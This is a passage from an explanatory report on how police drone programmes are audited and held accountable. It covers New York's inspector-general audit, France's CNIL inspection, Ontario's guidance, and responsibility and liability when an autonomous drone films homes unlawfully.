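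The Act also requires yearly audits by the Department of Investigation, the city's corruption watchdog, which is separate from the police and includes an inspector general for the NYPD. Each audit must assess whether the police follow their policies, describe known or suspected violations and recommend any changes to the policies.

The inspector general, Jeanene Barrett, chose drones for the audit she published in December 2024, after their use had grown quickly. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), police deployed drones 119 times in 2019 and 2,871 times in the first nine months of 2024. By then, police had 98 drones from six manufacturers.

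Barrett's staff went through the drone policy and a related policy on thermal cameras section by section, comparing them with the Act's requirements and with what police actually did. They read federal aviation rules, police procedures, training materials, operating manuals and purchase records, and they met police officials. They found the thermal camera policy sufficient, but they made six findings about the drone programme:

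1. The policy allowed only the Technical Assistance Response Unit, which supplies audio and video equipment to other bureaus, to operate and supervise drones. At least five other parts of the force had run their own drone operations without it, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division.
2. The head of a new, combined Drone Team reported to a deputy commissioner. Under the policy, the head of the drone programme should have reported directly to the chief of department.
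3. The policy left out several capabilities, including fully autonomous and pre-programmed flight, two- and three-dimensional mapping, two-way audio and an attachment for breaking windows.
4. The policy disclosed no health or safety risks, such as injuries from a crash or battery fires.
5. The policy still told the technical unit to keep a log of each flight, although police now entered this information in a central records system.
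6. The inspector general could not assess whether drone operations complied with the policies, because police had supplied deployment records for only the Transit Bureau.

### What the public policy left out

The police owned six Blackbird drones made by Nightingale Security. According to the manufacturer's brochure, a Blackbird can repeat a patrol at set times with a stored path, height and camera direction, recharge itself between flights, and launch on its own when a security alarm goes off. Some of the force's DJI drones had cameras that could lock on to a person or vehicle and keep it in the centre of the picture.

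Police records did not show that anyone was using these features at the time, although the force had announced that its first-responder drones would fly themselves to emergency calls. So the audit is evidence that the police had not told the public what they could do, but not that they were running secret autonomous patrols. An outside checker can discover a good deal without help from the police. Barrett's staff learned about many of the features from manufacturers' websites and manuals, though they had no such substitute for flight records.

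### The missing flight records

On 21 May 2024, the office asked police for a list of their drones with the manuals, the deployment records, the pilots' certificates and the FAA waivers. Police sent some of these on 13 December, and the request was still incomplete when the audit came out five days later. They supplied only two of their three current waivers.

The Transit Bureau's records mostly concerned people riding on trains, so they were a poor guide to the rest of the programme. Police figures show that deployments under the catch-all provision rose from five in 2022 to 387 in 2023 and 817 in the first nine months of 2024, or about three a day. These deployments need approval from the chief of department or someone the chief designates. At three a day, approval may have become routine, but without the other records the inspector general could not examine who had approved the flights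 or why.

### Ten recommendations and their results

The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations in a March 2025 letter. In its April 2026 annual report, the inspector general's office counted seven as implemented and three as partly implemented (New York City Department of Investigation, *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police*, 2026).

| | What the drone policy should do | Result by April 2026 |
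|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acknowledge that other units operate and supervise drones, and that all operations now run independently of the technical unit | Partly implemented. The second half is missing. |
| 2 | Describe who approves and supervises flights, and who reports to whom | Partly implemented. It has no reporting structure. |
| 3 | Require a federal pilot certificate for every operator | Implemented |
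| 4 | List all the capabilities of the fleet | Implemented |
| 5 | Refer readers to the thermal camera policy | Implemented |
| 6 | Require an observer when a pilot flies through video goggles, unless a waiver removes the requirement | Implemented |
| 7 | State whether only the technical unit keeps drone data, and give any rules for other units | Partly implemented. It names no units. |
| 8 | Explain that flight logs now go directly into the central records system | Implemented |
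| 9 | Disclose health and safety risks | Implemented |
| 10 | Discuss possible unequal effects of drones on protected groups | Implemented |

In their letter, the police agreed to write that other units operate and supervise drones, but they left out the part of the first recommendation about operations running independently of the technical unit. The new policy also leaves it out.

All ten of the inspector general's recommendations concern the wording of the policy. She found units flying outside the written rule and asked the police to rewrite the rule. That makes sense for an outdated instruction about logs, but the old rule also required the technical unit to assess each request for a drone, which gave people outside the requesting unit a chance to refuse. The new policy keeps that check for non-emergency flights. However, the audit had found that drone operations were running independently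 of the technical unit, and no recommendation asked the police to restore the unit's role or hand over the missing records.

The POST Act partly explains this, because it is a disclosure law and calls for recommendations about policies. But the city charter also lets the inspector general make recommendations about police operations, so she could have gone further.

### The current New York policy

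The NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), its new drone policy published on 4 February, discloses that drones can circle a scene, follow waypoints and use object recognition to track a person or vehicle during a pursuit, all under a pilot's supervision. Its example of a waypoint mission is a back-and-forth patrol along a beach to look for dangerous conditions. New Yorkers could not previously learn from the policy that pre-programmed patrols were possible.

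The entry for the Blackbird gives its top speed, its cameras and where it sends video. It omits the self-charging and repeated autonomous patrols that the 2024 audit singled out. The inspector general's office still judged that the police had implemented the recommendation to list all capabilities, which seems generous. It also accepted the new section on unequal effects, in which the police mainly state that they do not believe any exist.

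Police normally kept drone video for 30 days under the previous policy, but they now keep it for 39 months. This gives auditors much more time to request footage, but it also gives police much more time to search it for purposes unrelated to the flight. Both would have far less time under Minnesota's seven-day rule.

The police remain responsible for investigating misuse, either within the command concerned or through their Internal Affairs Bureau. In an earlier audit, from May 2024, the inspector general recommended a way to track whether police used each surveillance tool as its policy described, which would have been close to a compliance check for drones. The police rejected the recommendation, as they are free to do. Of the 275 recommendations the office made to them between 2015 and 2025, they had fully implemented 159 and rejected 47 by the April 2026 report.

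New York City Council has since strengthened the law, citing the gaps found by the audits (New York City Council, *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency*, 2025). *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (New York City Council, 2025) gives the Department of Investigation prompt access to a list of all police surveillance technologies, what each can do and which unit controls its data. The department can also get the rules on access and retention. The law does not mention flight logs or footage, so it would not have filled the biggest gap in the drone audit.

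### The French inspection of 2020

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated police drones with more success. In April 2020 its president wrote to the interior ministry after press reports that police were using drones to enforce the lockdown. She got no answer, so on 7 May she opened an inspection. The CNIL sent questionnaires to the ministry, two police services and a gendarmerie unit, and received replies by the end of the month.

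The ministry had claimed that nobody in its drone footage was identifiable. On 9 July inspectors went to the Paris police headquarters and had officers fly a drone. The CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021) explains that people were identifiable in the test flight. The drones flew at 30 to 120 metres and could magnify the picture between six and twenty times.

The inspection also found uses beyond the lockdown, including surveillance of drug dealing, demonstrations and illegal street riding. The ministry then argued that its new blurring software solved the problem, but it had introduced the software only in late August, after many of the flights, and pilots still saw clear pictures. At the hearing in December, the ministry's representatives denied that police staff could see the video unblurred. But according to a technical note the ministry had submitted, an engineer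 with the right permissions could change the system to get the clear video.

In January 2021 the CNIL found that the flights had no legal basis, that the ministry had never assessed their privacy risks and that it had not properly informed the public. It published its decision, which reprimanded the ministry and ordered it to stop collecting personal data with police drones until France had rules allowing it.

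The ministry had told the CNIL that it would not give up its drones even temporarily, because they had become an "operational necessity". The CNIL could order the ministry to stop flying them. It can penalise most organisations up to €100,000 for each day they delay complying with such an order, but French law exempts the state from these penalties.

This was still a much stronger intervention than New York's because it covered the flights themselves, not just their description. The CNIL's task was also easier because France had no rules for these flights, so inspectors did not need to search thousands of logs for violations. Now that prefects authorise patrols, an inspector would need to compare each flight with the order authorising it, and a single test flight would not be enough.

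### Ontario's commissioner and police boards

Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, who oversees the Canadian province's privacy laws, has relied more on advice. The office first issued guidance on drones in 2012 and later commissioned the sociologist Scott Thompson to study what police drones could do. Thompson (2025), in *The Existing and Emergent State of UAV/RPAS/Drones Surveillance Capacities and Law Enforcement*, found that much of the existing privacy advice no longer fit police practice. That advice depended on police knowing a flight's plan and purpose beforehand and being able to notify the public, which is hard when a drone flies to every emergency call.

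Thompson also warned about routine patrols over "hot spots", because an elevated camera can record people's daily movements and whom they meet. According to the study, the best cameras on Ontario's police drones can in theory identify a person 457 metres away, though about 289 metres is realistic. A drone 60 metres above the middle of the flooded district is a little over 200 metres from the street beyond the nearest cordon. A prefect who knew these figures could therefore reject a claim that the drone was too far away to recognise anyone there.

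The commissioner updated the guidance on 17 August 2026, according to DWW's *Updated Guidance on Police Use of Drones Issued*. Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner updates guidance governing law enforcement’s use of drones* describes the guidance as a mix of legal requirements and best practices for police and the boards that oversee them. The study's call for new privacy solutions thus led to new advice within about 17 months, but it is too early to tell whether it has changed how police fly drones.

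The office can also work directly with a police force. In Hamilton, it took part in a review of the local police drone policy while the Canadian Civil Liberties Association was calling on the force to suspend its drones immediately. According to IAPP's *Ontario police service, privacy commissioner reviewing drone policy*, privacy officials had not opened a formal investigation and had received no complaints about the drones. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the programme had no problems, because people cannot complain about a drone they did not notice, and Thompson points out that drones are becoming smaller and harder to spot.

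Ontario's police boards are civilian bodies that set policy for a force but do not direct individual operations. In Ottawa, a policy adviser, Shraddha Badaravada, briefed board members on drones. According to Compass News' *Ottawa Police Services Board grapples with increasingly advanced drone technology*, she described today's drones as human-operated tools "with accountable people behind every flight" but said greater autonomy was coming. With this early notice, a board can write rules for autonomous patrols before police buy the software. To check later that police follow those rules, its members would need flight records and someone who can interpret them.

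### How the checkers compare

The ratings below reflect how each body performed in these cases as well as its formal powers.

| Body | Independence | Access to records | Technical skill | Power to stop or change a programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's inspector general | Strong. The office belongs to a separate city department. | Weak. Police supplied one bureau's deployment records. | Moderate. Staff found hidden features in manufacturers' documents. | Weak. The office can only recommend. |
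| CNIL, in 2020–21 | Strong | Strong, once the formal inspection began | Strong. Inspectors had police fly a drone and saw through the claims about blurring. | Moderate. It could order a halt but not fine the state for each day of delay. |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Strong | Untested. The Hamilton review was not a formal investigation. | Moderate. The office paid for an outside study. | Moderate. It can investigate and decide complaints, but its guidance is advice. |
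| Ottawa's police board | Moderate. Its members are civilians, but it also governs the force. | Untested | Weak. Members depend on briefings. | Moderate. It can change policy but does not direct flights. |

None of these bodies has compared a long series of drone patrols with what the police had permission to do. French judges can suspend a prefect's order, but they mostly examine the reasons for a patrol, not what the drone later filmed. WIRED's analysis in Chula Vista came closest to a large compliance check, but its reporters had no official powers.

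### What civil-liberties groups propose

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called for tighter controls in a July 2023 report by its policy analyst Jay Stanley. Only 15 US police departments then had waivers to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police drones could soon crisscross the skies. Cities need to be ready* (2023). Over 1,000 public safety agencies now have such waivers, so Stanley was largely right to warn that these flights would spread quickly.

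Stanley wanted police to use these drones only in serious emergencies and to publish data on every flight. He argued that the data, if properly audited, could deter officers from flying them for improper reasons, according to StateScoop's *‘Drones as first responders’ programs need guardrails, says ACLU*. Route Fifty's *Policing police drones* (2023) reports that the ACLU also asked for limits on data collection, standards for audits and public descriptions of what the drones can do.

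Limiting drones to serious emergencies would rule out most scheduled patrols. It might also rule out the flooded district's patrol after the first night, when the danger to life has passed but the empty homes still need protection. A narrower ban on routine patrol would allow this if the police defined "routine" properly. New York's policy is poorly worded. It prohibits using drones "for routine foot patrol by officers", a phrase that Vital City's *How Not to Use NYPD Drones* calls somewhat ambiguous. It is unclear how a ban on foot patrol applies to drones, and the same policy describes a drone going back and forth along a beach. A clearer rule would forbid any flight without an emergency call, a warrant or a written order for a particular place and period.

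Published flight data and independent audits reveal different problems. Residents can use a published map to spot a drone that keeps returning to one street. An auditor has to check the zoom setting and who later searched the video, because residents have no way to see either.

### How police reply

Police forces often answer that they already have enough safeguards. CJTTEC notes that many US agencies consult residents before starting a drone programme, some publish flight dashboards, and agencies must employ certified pilots. New York's police also point to encrypted video, supervisors, internal investigations and a form officers complete for every mission.

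Most of these safeguards address other risks. A pilot certificate shows that an officer knows the aviation rules, and encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the footage. Neither shows whether the police had a good reason to film a street. New York's public reports give only the number of deployments by reason and borough, so nobody can use them to check an individual flight. Police there deployed drones 2,595 times in the first three months of 2026, including 2,075 times as first responders, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NYPD Stands Up Permanent Counter-Drone Unit Under Safer Skies Act*.

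FAA waivers cover only flight safety, so they don't fill this gap. But a city council could require an outside audit before its police apply to renew their waiver, which would give the police a strong reason to keep complete records until then. The first of the new waivers expire in spring 2029, according to DroneXL.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A live map of a patrol would help a burglar avoid it, and a published log could reveal whom detectives are watching. These are reasons to withhold the information from the public, but not from an auditor. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025) already makes this distinction for the names of surveillance products. Police may withhold a name from the public if publishing it would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation, but they must explain why. They may not withhold it from the Department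 of Investigation, which can announce that the secrecy was unjustified. The city could treat flight logs the same way, giving the inspector general full and immediate access and the public a delayed, less detailed version.

Cost is the weakest of the three objections, because an official auditor can watch the original footage without anyone blurring it first. New York's first-responder drones can fly for about 30 minutes, so watching 299 flights, the sample needed to detect a 1% breach rate, would take about 19 working days. Doing this every quarter would take about 75 days a year, or roughly a third of a full-time job. Reading the orders and logs would take more time, but the total would still be small for a force with around a hundred drones.

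An audit like this is impossible without the records. In New York, getting them took seven months of letters, and the police faced no automatic consequence for the delay. The prefect who authorises the flooded district's patrol could avoid this by making each night's flights depend on the auditor receiving the previous night's records. The police would send the drone's log, camera data and footage to an auditor outside the force by noon. If anything was missing, the drone would stay in its dock that evening until the auditor had the complete records. This would give the police their own reason to send them on time.

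## Who answers when a drone exceeds its limits

Suppose the auditor reviews the second night over the flooded district and finds two minutes of video of a couple in their bedroom, in one of the occupied homes across the street. The records may show how the camera came to point there, but they don't settle who should answer for it, partly because "answering" for a breach can mean several things.

A person causes a breach if it would not have happened without them. The officer who launched the drone helped to cause the filming, but nobody would blame the officer for that alone. A person deserves blame only if they could have foreseen the breach and prevented it. Legal liability can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that some civil claims require only a fairly simple causal link, whereas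 criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently.

The couple may also want an explanation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes "answerability", which concerns who is the right person to give one, from "accountability", which concerns who deserves blame or punishment. A commander who did nothing wrong can still owe the couple an explanation of why a police drone filmed them.

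### Four versions of one breach

The same two minutes of video could come about in at least four ways, and different people could have stopped it each time.

The order may have been too broad. For example, the prefect signs a map that covers both sides of the street, and the order leaves out the rule against aiming cameras at homes. Officers enter the order's limits correctly and the drone keeps to them. The prefect and the commander who wrote the request could have foreseen that the drone would film the houses, because they are on the map, and either could have prevented it by redrawing the boundary. The supervisor has less of an excuse than it seems, since French law bars police from aiming cameras at homes even when the order doesn't say so.

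An officer may also enter a sound order wrongly. For example, the order may require the camera to point at least 70 degrees below the horizon near a cordon, and the officer types 7. This kind of mistake is easy to foresee. The officer could have checked the number, the commander could have required a second officer to read it back, and the vendor could have made the software reject any angle that lets the camera see past the cordon. Comparing the flight with the stored settings would not reveal the error, so the auditor has to compare the flight with the order itself.

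In another version, the order and settings are correct but the drone departs from the plan. Its software classes the resident who has come back for her medicine as a person in danger and keeps the camera on her as she walks home. The drone stays in the district, but its camera shows the bedroom next to her front door. The supervisor is on the radio about someone else. Nobody in the force could have predicted this exact manoeuvre, but the vendor's engineers knew that the software could change its task in flight, and whoever approved it for police use should have known too. The force could have switched that function off or used a separate program to limit the camera.

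Finally, the supervisor may have ignored an alert. A fault turns the camera towards the homes, and the supervisor sees the warning but does nothing, although one click would end the filming. Whether anyone else could have prevented this depends on why the supervisor did nothing. If the same warning had already appeared thirty times that night for no reason, or if the supervisor was in the tenth hour of a shift, the people who set the alarm threshold and the rota could have foreseen the result.

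### The responsibility gap

The drone that follows the resident home is the hardest case, because no person chose what it did. Some philosophers think that with enough autonomy nobody can fairly take the blame. The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn while in use. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
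2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells operators what it will do, which gives them control and therefore responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Neither of them, then, has enough control to be responsible for that behaviour.
5. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so more and more harm will have nobody responsible for it.

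One example is a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself since it was installed.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weak one. A dog owner can predict that an untrained dog off its lead may bite somebody, even without knowing whom. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Likewise, a police force that buys software able to change a drone's task in flight knows that the drone may some day follow the wrong person.

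Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a related argument to war. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned buyers about the weapon's limits, and they have less control over it the more it learns for itself. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't bear full responsibility themselves, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

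The usual answer is that whoever sends the machine out accepts the risk, as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow agrees that this works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but argues that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it means punishing an officer for decisions the officer did not control. Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". Schulzke instead uses the military chain of command to settle who is responsible in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*.

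In *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, Sinclair (2018) quotes with approval the view that those who decide to use fully autonomous robots in policing should stay accountable to innocent victims, however good the programming.

That reply is stronger for police than for armies. Sparrow worries about unfair punishment, and a force can compensate the couple and explain what happened without punishing anyone. Police also have less excuse for handing over decisions, because they can nearly always choose a drone that follows a fixed route, whereas an army may fear losing to an enemy with faster machines. The documented police patrols follow fixed routes, and Sparrow accepts that weapons with only this kind of independence raise no new problem of responsibility.

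The gap could be real for planning software that learns from its own detections for years. By then the officers who approved it may have left their posts, and their successors may be unable to explain why it sends the drone down one street and not another.

### Blame on the nearest officer

In practice, people usually find someone to blame after an accident, and it is often the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how the American press and official reports explained failures of automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

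In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level and managers had ignored the recurring blockage that started the accident. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. When they lowered the nose, which was the right response, the stall warning came back on. All 228 people on board were killed. News reports focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

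The nearest equivalent to a drone supervisor is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

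Elish does not argue that operators are always blameless, or that they are wrongly blamed after every accident. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. Misplaced blame is more likely when the accident is immediately famous and the operator could see that something was wrong. The research covers public perceptions in a few famous cases, not court judgments, so it can't show how often courts blame the wrong person.

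The ignored alert in the flooded district has both features that worry Elish. If the video leaked, reporters would soon learn that an officer had seen a warning and done nothing. The force could reduce the risk of making the officer a scapegoat by publishing, with its first statement, how long the shift was, how many drones the officer was watching and how many false alerts there were that night. Those facts might also count against the officer, who would have little defence if they showed someone fresh, with one drone to watch and no false alerts.

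### Two conditions for meaningful control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for saying that people really controlled an automated system. They draw on theories of free will, which concern when people control their own actions.

Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when circumstances change. One example is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have failed on a husky in snow. A camera program that avoids homes only when their lights are on would fail in the same way during a power cut.

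Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designed or used the system must be able to understand what it can do and must recognise that others may justly hold them accountable for its effects. That person can be far from the event. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Kozlovski adds that "the system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around the machine, so a supervisor's failure counts as a failure of the system.

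| What went wrong | Did the system track the right reasons? | Can anyone trace it to a person who understood? |
|---|---|---|
| The order was too broad. | No, if the residents' legal protection counts. The drone did respond to the prefect's reasons. | Yes. The prefect and the commander could both read the map. |
| An officer entered the order wrongly. | No. The camera followed a typing error. | Yes, if the officer or the commander knew what the setting did |
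| The drone departed from the plan. | No. The software treated a walk home as an emergency. | Only if somebody who approved the software knew that it could do this |
| The supervisor ignored an alert. | No. The software gave the right warning, but nobody acted on it. | Yes. It leads to the supervisor, or to whoever set an impossible shift. |

Tracking fails in every row because a breach is by definition a failure to respect something that matters. Tracing is more useful here because it differs between rows. It is most doubtful when the drone departs from its plan, and police can remedy that before the first flight by having a named person learn what the software can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that operators should check whether a system will let them do their duty before they start, and that designers must make this check possible. A supervisor could test the stop button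 and the camera warning at the start of every shift.

Kozlovski points out that reasons don't always favour one course of action, and the theory is less helpful when good reasons conflict. Suppose someone is struggling in the water in front of the occupied homes. Filming may help rescuers, but it also records the families behind the windows. If filming and not filming are both defensible, a supervisor can't use the tracking condition to decide which the drone should do. The prefect has to rank the reasons in the patrol order.

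### Command given in advance

If supervisors can't watch well for ten hours, police could rely more on decisions people make before the flight. The US government has defended a version of this for weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's argument that people can exercise judgement through automation, while an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little.

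*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for military systems, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would work with the system in simulations and exercises, then authorise particular actions for later. The simulations would slow down software that acts too fast for people to follow and speed up slow operations. A flood patrol is a slow operation. At twenty times normal speed, a ten-hour night lasts half an hour, so a commander could watch several simulated nights in an afternoon, including some in which a resident comes home.

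The prefect's order is already a modest directive of this kind. It would not have prevented the filming by itself in any of the four versions, but an investigator can compare the flight with it. Devitt expects a directive to offer the same benefit when something goes wrong.

Some critics of autonomous weapons object that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, because circumstances change. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such directives to meet legal and ethical concerns. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar proposal, that proper NATO targeting procedures are enough to keep an autonomous weapon under control. They accept that control doesn't require somebody nearby at the time, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for every future system.

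The medical comparison is also weak because patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas a police commander would be making advance decisions about other people's privacy. Advance command is therefore safest for decisions that restrict the drone, such as a ban on following anyone out of the district. A directive that lets the drone do more, such as following a suspected burglar, should need a person's approval at the time.

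### Suing officers and cities in the United States

If the flooded district were in an American city, the couple could sue the officers for violating their constitutional rights, but they would first have to show that the filming was a "search". The Supreme Court has allowed police to look into private property with the naked eye from aircraft at 400 and 1,000 feet. But in 2001 it held that police need a warrant to examine a home with a thermal imager, which the public did not generally use. Sinclair concludes that police probably can't use a drone's sensors to breach the privacy of a home without a warrant. That protection may weaken as more people buy thermal cameras.

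The officers could then claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues explain that courts look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. They describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had found it unlawful to release a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court decided that the two cases were not similar enough. With every new drone camera or software feature, police can point to another such difference. Even if the couple won, the officers' employer would usually pay the damages.

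Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but since the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *Monell*, they are liable for constitutional violations only if an official policy or custom caused the violation. A plaintiff could readily meet this test for the broad order, because it was a written policy of filming both sides of the street. The typing error would be hard to sue over, since one officer's slip is not a policy. To sue over the ignored alert, the couple would probably have to show that the city knew its supervisors were missing warnings and did nothing.

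State law can make a remedy easier to get. Florida's drone statute, for example, lets people sue a police agency for unlawful drone surveillance and bars the resulting evidence from criminal trials.

### Excluded evidence and aviation penalties

Suppose the video also shows stolen televisions in the couple's bedroom and police charge them. A US court can exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search, but does not always do so. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer wrongly listed an active warrant. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun they found, because the mistake was isolated negligence. A prosecutor would surely make the same argument about a 7 in place of a 70. Exclusion also doesn't help innocent people who are never charged, because there is no trial at which a court could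 exclude the video.

In January 2026 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told its staff to take enforcement action whenever a drone operator endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or flies to further another crime, according to *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), an alert from AAAE, a US association of airport executives. Before then, the FAA had often settled such cases by educating the operator. Since April, first-time offenders have been able to admit a minor violation in return for a smaller penalty, unless they broke a temporary flight restriction, such as one over a disaster area.

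These penalties could apply if the patrol drone crossed the hospital's helipad, but normally would not if it filmed a bedroom from permitted airspace. They also tend to fall on the person most directly involved in the flight. Part 91, the rules that cover many police waivers, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, even though automation now does much of the flying. The proposed Part 108 would move responsibility to the organisation.

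### Claims against European states

In Europe, the couple would usually claim against the state. The EU's directive on police data (2016/680) requires member states to give people a right to compensation, including for distress, when their personal data is processed unlawfully. This covers the filming more directly than the American routes do, and the couple would not need to find a nearly identical earlier case.

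People filmed by the drone would still have to prove damage. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation is not enough on its own for compensation, although the harm need not be serious. Courts may well apply the same rule to police data, so awards would likely be small. Few people would hire a lawyer over two minutes of video, and many would never learn that it existed.

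French law also distinguishes between faults an official commits in doing the job and purely personal faults. The state is liable for a mistyped angle or a badly drawn map, but a supervisor who kept the camera on a bedroom for private amusement could have to pay damages personally.

### Claims against manufacturers

Qualified immunity may push American victims to sue the company that made the drone. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the robot works as designed but police use it for a harmful purpose, police should be liable. If it malfunctions during a proper task, courts could presume that the vendor was at fault and let it present evidence to the contrary. If it completes a proper task in an unexpected and harmful way, such as following the resident home, perhaps both should be liable. They suggest that police should bear more liability as the robot becomes more autonomous,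 to give them a reason to supervise it closely. This is the reverse of the usual view about self-driving cars.

They also propose a compensation fund modelled on the US scheme for vaccine injuries. Vendors and police would pay into it, with higher charges for riskier products, and victims could claim without overcoming qualified immunity. The fund would pay victims quickly but might leave them without an explanation.

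The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes the liability rules for drones placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused their damage. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability simply by arguing, like the one in the lift example, that the machine had changed itself.

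The directive would help someone injured by a falling drone far more than it would help the couple. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, and an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. Drones already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985.

### Who answered in Paris and New York

The best-documented case of police drones flying without permission is still from Paris in 2020, and the interior ministry answered for it rather than the pilots or their commanders. That seems right, because the ministry had sent officers out without any rules to follow. But the CNIL, France's data protection authority, could only reprimand the ministry and order it to stop. It can't award compensation, so anyone the drones had filmed would have had to bring a separate claim.

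In New York, where several units flew drones outside the written policy, there was even less accountability, because the inspector general's audit led only to changes in the policy.

People decided to launch the drones in both cities, so neither case shows who answers when the software itself chooses an unlawful course. A judge in such a case would have to start with the signed order, the settings and the software version. Without those records, the judge might not be able to distinguish the drone that followed the resident home from one whose supervisor had ignored an alert, and the supervisor would probably take the blame.
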